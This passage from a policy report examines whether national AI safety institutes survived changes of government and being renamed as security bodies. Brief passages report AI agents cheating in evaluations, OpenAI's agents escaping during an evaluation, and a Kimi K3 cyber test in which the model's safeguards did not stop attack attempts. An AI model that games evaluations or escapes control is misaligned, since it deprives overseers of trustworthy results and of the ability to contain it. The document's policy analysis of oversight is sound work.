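On 29 November de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, AISI's research director, sent Burnham a four-page letter, and he had it published the next day. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their main conclusions. They wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model always acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. They also wrote that AI was already doing much of the work of building new models. OpenAI had valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

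When Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of parliamentary committee chairs, he also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, The Straits Times reported.

Burnham calls the G20 agreement that he wants the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

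1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could write reporting and independent checks into law now. The commitment to AI that does what people want is much harder to meet because, as AISI's directors had just told Burnham, nobody knows how to ensure it. A government could sign in good faith and be unable to comply unless it was also willing to stop developers from building systems they cannot control. The announcement does not commit governments to doing that. Another obstacle is that the United States belongs to the G20, and Trump opposes global regulation of AI.

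Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. Ministers did not say how much of the new money AISI would get, and judging by the list, much of it will probably pay for ordinary cyber defence.

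Although the handover to Burnham put AI growth first, four months later the prime minister was spending a good deal of his time on severe AI risk. He had inherited an institute that could brief him, but the warnings from laboratory staff in September and the attack on a government department in November gave him reasons to listen.

### Canada under Carney

Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and suspended Canada's Parliament until March, which ended every bill it had not yet passed. One of them contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022. The act would have regulated "high-impact" systems, and ministers had proposed adding duties for developers of general-purpose models. The bill had spent more than a year in committee, where critics complained that the act left too much to be defined in later regulations.

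Mark Carney became Liberal leader and prime minister in March and won an election in April. He appointed Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon. Solomon said in June that Canada had put too much weight on warnings and regulation, and that the government would now focus on AI's economic benefits. He did not revive the bill in its old form.

Canada's AI safety institute survived the change of prime minister from Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney in March 2025. Its budget was small, so cancelling it would have saved Carney's government very little. Later that year, the institute joined a £15 million programme, led by the UK's AI Security Institute, to study how to make AI systems behave as intended.

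Under the same party, Canada kept its small AI safety institute but dropped its large AI bill. The bill was in trouble before Trudeau resigned, so Carney did not cause its failure, but he chose not to revive it. The institute imposed no requirements on anyone, so Solomon could keep it while changing almost everything he said about regulation.

### South Korea under Lee

South Korea passed its frontier law during a constitutional crisis. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him eleven days later. On 26 December members of both main parties voted almost unanimously for the AI Basic Act. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the election in June.

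The act is meant to promote the industry as well as regulate it. It requires developers of models above a computing threshold, which the government later set at 10^26 operations, to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to monitor for accidents. It also writes the safety institute into law, which neither Britain nor the United States has done with its own institute.

Lee wanted South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers and promised heavy investment. Start-ups asked for more time, and some legislators proposed postponing the regulatory duties for three years. The government let the law take effect on schedule in January 2026 but said it would not impose fines for at least a year. The maximum fine is 30 million won (around $20,000), which is negligible for a leading developer.

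A new president kept the law but made it very lenient at first. The danger, which Patashnik would recognise, is that a duty without enforcement can stay on the books for years and change nothing. But a later government that becomes worried about AI will already have the duties, the threshold and the institute, and will need only to enforce the duties or raise the fine.

### Scoring five handovers

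The table below scores what each country had when its leader changed. The American entry covers the institute and Biden's executive order together.

| | Britain 2024 | US 2025 | Canada 2025 | South Korea 2025 | Britain 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Own budget | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| No partisan label | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dependent constituencies | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
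| Useful to security services | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Staff who stayed | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

What happened afterwards looks like this.

| | Britain 2024 | US 2025 | Canada 2025 | South Korea 2025 | Britain 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Kept | Stayed small | Kept | Unclear | Probably raised |
| Staff | Mostly kept | Director left, testers stayed | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |
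| Powers | Promised bill never came | Reporting duty repealed | Lapsed bill not revived | Law took effect | Clause tabled |
| Leader's attention | Fell | Fell until 2026 | Fell | Stayed on growth | Rose |

Powers are more likely to survive a change of government if they are set out in a statute. South Korea's duties took effect under a president from another party, while Trump was able to end Biden's reporting duty on his first day because it rested on an executive order. The British and Canadian bills could not protect any powers because neither had been passed. Institutes can survive without a statute, as the British, American and Canadian ones have.

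The partisan label best explains why the American case went worse than the others. Conservatives had launched AISI, and Labour had criticised them for doing too little, so Starmer lost nothing politically by keeping it. Trump had campaigned against Biden's order, but his officials kept the testers. From January 2027 Democrats will control Congress under a Republican president. Lewis's results suggest that agencies are safer under divided government, because their defenders usually control one of the branches.

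Institutes that are useful to the security services tend to get more money and attention. AISI had worked with the intelligence agencies from the start, and the American body regained importance when Mythos made testing a matter of cyber defence. The Canadian and South Korean institutes, which mostly do research, survived without close security ties but gained little influence. In 2026 the British and American leaders both moved their testers closer to their own offices, much as Lewis found that presidents rearrange agencies in wartime. A body close to the leader gets a hearing more easily but loses some of the insulation that helped agencies last.

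Having a separate budget doesn't explain well which programmes survived. Canada's five-year commitment kept its institute open while ministers lost interest in regulation, but Starmer's government cancelled computing projects that had also been promised money. The institutes' low cost may have mattered more than how they were funded, since closing any of them would have saved little.

The groups that depend on AI safety programs are weak in every country. Some developers value the tests, and academics in Canada receive grants, but neither group is comparable to the pensioners who defended Medicare. A company that dislikes a test result could also quickly turn from supporter to opponent.

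Staff mattered most in Britain, where de Zoete and Leung could explain the work to successive prime ministers. But it is hard to tell whether institutes survive because their staff stay, since people also stay when they expect an institute to survive. In the United States, the testers stayed after the director left and could do the work when Trump's officials wanted it in 2026, but they had not persuaded anyone to want it before then.

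### New leaders from the same party

Two of the five handovers, Canada's and Britain's in 2026, took place within one party. They are arguably weak evidence, because each new leader had the same members of parliament and largely the same commitments, and would have embarrassed colleagues by scrapping their work. Japan's institute has also outlasted Fumio Kishida, but his successors came from his own party.

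If British ministers close their predecessors' agencies to make a mark, as James and colleagues found, a successor from the same party is a real threat to an agency. Greasley and Hanretty found that a new governing party brought no extra risk, which suggests that an election in Britain is not necessarily a greater threat than a change of leader within the governing party. But AISI is a unit inside the government's central office, and neither study covered such units. Burnham's abolition of the science department was also a more drastic reorganisation than anything Starmer had done to AISI after winning an election.

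The objection still has force. Narayan, the AI minister under Starmer, kept the job in 2026, so AISI had no new minister trying to outdo a predecessor. Burnham's later interest in loss of control followed alarming events that might have prompted the same interest from Starmer.

South Korea is also an easier test than it looks, because Lee inherited an act that his own party had voted for as the assembly majority. The whole government passed to the other side only in Britain in 2024 and the United States in 2025. In both countries the government testing bodies survived, but no binding duty on developers did. We cannot tell from two cases whether a statute would have stopped Trump, who might have asked the Republican Congress to repeal it.

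Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029. AISI will be nearly six years old at that point, just past the age at which Carpenter and Lewis found American agencies most at risk. Unless Parliament gives the institute a legal basis before then, a new prime minister could move it, shrink it or close it without a vote.

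## Whether a security label keeps the substance of safety

An AI safety institute can survive a change of government and still lose its purpose. In 2025 Britain and the United States both replaced the word "safety" in the names of their testing bodies, Britain with "security" and the United States with "standards and innovation". The United States also gave its body a mandate centred on national security.

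### What the renamings changed on paper

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. He said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which was not quite accurate, because AISI's founding plan had listed bias among the harms it would test for.

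AISI also edited its public pages, according to Rachovitsa in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. It changed "societal impacts" to "societal resilience" and removed references to unequal outcomes and public accountability. Rachovitsa, who teaches human rights law at Nottingham, criticizes the change.

Under Biden, the American institute's mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists who worked with the institute, as Rachovitsa notes. Concern about bias took a new direction in July 2025, when Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that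 meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

The third American name followed Trump's campaign to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter's use of "AI" while a telecommunications failure had grounded every flight in the country. The renaming barely changed the testers' instructions. The opening sentence of their mandate matches the one Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* gives for CAISI, except that "SI" replaces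 "AI".

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the rest of the mandate. Staff must make voluntary agreements with developers, concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and examine adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. They must also oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and ensure American dominance of international standards, duties that are unrelated to testing for danger.

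| | UK, 2023 to February 2025 | UK since then | US, 2023 to June 2025 | US since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and individual rights | Yes | Dropped | Yes | Dropped |
| Cyber and biological misuse | Yes | Yes, with crime added | Yes | Yes, as the main task |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not named |
| Foreign models | No special role | Tests some Chinese models | No special role | Added |
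| Opposing foreign regulation | No | No | No | Added |

### The case for a security label

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a process they called securitisation. A leader presents a problem as a threat to survival, and if the audience agrees, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Supporters of a security label for AI want the speed and money this brings, while critics worry about the secrecy and loss of open argument.

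Supporters of the security label can point to American politics. By early 2025 Trump's side associated the word "safety" with Biden, so an office with that name was an easy target. Under another name, its staff could run the same tests as national defence. Trump's administration also moved towards oversight on security grounds after Mythos. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees a more cautious approach in the June order and in a national security memorandum issued four days later.

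There are also practical reasons to focus on security. AISI's tests for biological weapons already depend on help from the intelligence agencies, and companies may be more willing to share unreleased models with people who are used to keeping secrets. Bias is a matter of AI ethics, and Britain already has regulators for equality and data protection. An institute with about a hundred specialists may do more good by studying dangers that nobody else in government can measure.

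If supporters of the security label are right, budgets should have held steady or grown in 2025 and 2026, developers should have shared more models, and politicians who disliked "safety" should have defended the testers. Work on loss of control should also have continued under the new names.

### The case against it

Security work usually assumes an enemy, so officials trained to look for hostile states and criminals may give little attention to a model that deceives its own developers without any enemy's involvement. Limiting tests to "demonstrable" risks makes this worse. Rachovitsa points out that risks remain speculative until somebody researches them, so a body that waits for a demonstration may never produce one. The director of South Korea's institute made a similar point in response to the British and American changes: "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear."

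Critics also expect secrecy to protect governments and companies, not only the public. If only officials see a test result, outside scientists can't check it, and nobody outside will know if officials ignore it. A tester required to promote national advantage also has a reason to look harder for faults in a rival country's products than in domestic ones.

If this view is right, we would expect the renamed bodies to have studied fewer kinds of risk, published less, tested more foreign models and lost control over their own results. Rachovitsa makes the strongest claim, writing that both bodies now focus only on security risks.

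### Loss of control under the new names

Rachovitsa's claim is too strong for Britain. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists safeguards, alignment and control among the solutions it works on. Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers intend, and control means limiting the damage if it doesn't. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, AISI launched its £15 million alignment programme, with Canada's institute among the partners. The letter from AISI's directors to Burnham was mostly about models that people might be unable to control.

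AISI has also kept some work on society, including a study of how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science* in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with 19 models. Rachovitsa had thought that AISI's new research agenda left little room for such research on human influence. The institute has stopped working on bias, as Kyle said it would, but bias was never what distinguished AI safety from AI ethics.

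The American record is worse. In March 2026 NIST (2026) gave CAISI five areas of focus: adoption of AI across the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None is about preventing severe harm to the public, although secure deployment could include it.

Some useful technical work continued anyway. CAISI staff wrote about AI agents that cheat in evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* offered draft advice for comment on making tests valid and repeatable. Under the third name, staff published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, according to NIST. OpenAI's agents had escaped during an evaluation that July, so this guidance comes closer to addressing loss of control than the mandate does. Staff are also taking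 comments until 22 February 2027 on how to measure uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do, for example in making a weapon.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's order of 2 June. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story. CAISI was to keep testing models internally. Officials were worried at the time that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, so they had a respectable reason for caution.

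Three weeks later, Republican Senator Ted Budd objected, asking Cairncross and Michael Kratsios to let CAISI's testers publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He noted that the June order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News confirmed that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and reported that Congress had been asking why since August.

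NIST has stopped publishing assessments of American models but still publishes them for Chinese ones. It released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July and one of Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, after which anybody could download the model. NIST (2026) warns that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

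AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. In one, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the other, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, the model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

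The cyber test results were useful to anyone who defends a network, and they came out before Kimi K3's weights did. But the testers concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems "when directed to do so". Loss of control also depends on what a model does without being told, as the behavior of OpenAI's agents had shown that same month, and a cyber test can leave that unmeasured.

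CAISI's public reviews already covered Chinese models before the June instruction, including several from DeepSeek and, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, an earlier Moonshot model. The last public review of an American model on NIST's list is a 2024 pre-release test done jointly with AISI, when both bodies still had "safety" in their names. CAISI had done 40 or more evaluations by May 2026, but it had published only a small part of them even before officials told it to stop publishing.

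Some of this secrecy has an innocent explanation. Developers expect confidentiality when they hand over an unreleased model, whereas anyone can test a model with open weights. AISI also withheld names before it had a security label, and in May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colours. But confidentiality agreements with developers can't explain why the White House has kept its testing framework secret. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents even after a settlement with the group that had sued for them.

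National advantage also seems to affect which questions the testers ask. CAISI's headline finding on DeepSeek V4 was that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI tested open models, including DeepSeek V4, on hacking alone and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measures differ, so the figures do not conflict. But defenders can use AISI's result to estimate how soon dangerous abilities will reach everyone, while CAISI's is mostly a measure of how far ahead Americans are.

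### Money, access and political cover

Events in the United States fit the supporters' prediction about access. Three more developers signed testing agreements with CAISI in 2026, and CAISI renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Budd, a Republican, also defended the testers in his letter, though he valued them partly for exposing weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

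The American body's budget is still a fraction of that of Britain's AISI, and the head of NIST is also its acting director. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks. The American body's survival under a new name is weak evidence that the name saved it, because nobody can say whether it would have survived as the AI Safety Institute.

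In Britain, AISI kept its budget and early access to the leading models, including Mythos. But Labour had already kept the institute for seven months under its old name, and no one was campaigning to close it. In September 2026, the White House used the security argument to justify interrupting the institute's access to new models. Governments that treat models as security assets become more reluctant to share them, even with allies.

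The new vocabulary took some time to spread outside government. Britain and the United States proposed removing "safety" from the international network's name, and the other members at first refused, according to Rachovitsa. They accepted a new name in December 2025.

The British and American institutes changed their names within four months of each other, but only the American one lost its freedom to publish and most of its work on loss of control. The outcomes differed because of who directs each institute and what it is for. Britain's AISI has no duty to promote British companies abroad, and most of the frontier models it tests come from other countries.

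### A test for a renamed institute

As Rost explains, the political scientist Mark Bovens holds that an organisation is accountable only if others can see what it does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Together with the British and American records, these conditions suggest four questions to ask about any institute that changes its name.

1. Does it still spend money and publish work on a severe harm that involves no enemy, such as loss of control?
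2. Since the change, has it published an unfavourable result about a company that its own government wants to succeed?
3. Can its scientists publish a result that officials dislike?
4. Can anyone make a developer answer for a bad result, and impose consequences?

AISI still covers loss of control under its security label. It has published results on American models, but an unfavourable report on Google DeepMind would be a harder test, because the company is based in London and has signed a new research agreement with the institute. It is unclear how much freedom AISI's scientists would have if ministers objected. Nobody in Britain can yet compel a developer to act on the institute's results.

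CAISSI's only output on loss of control is its incident guidance, and officials outside it decide whether to publish its model reviews. Yet the American government has already delayed the release of two companies' models, so it can impose consequences that Britain can't. The public can't tell whether the test results justified the delays. Publishing a review of one American model would begin to change that and would not need a new law.
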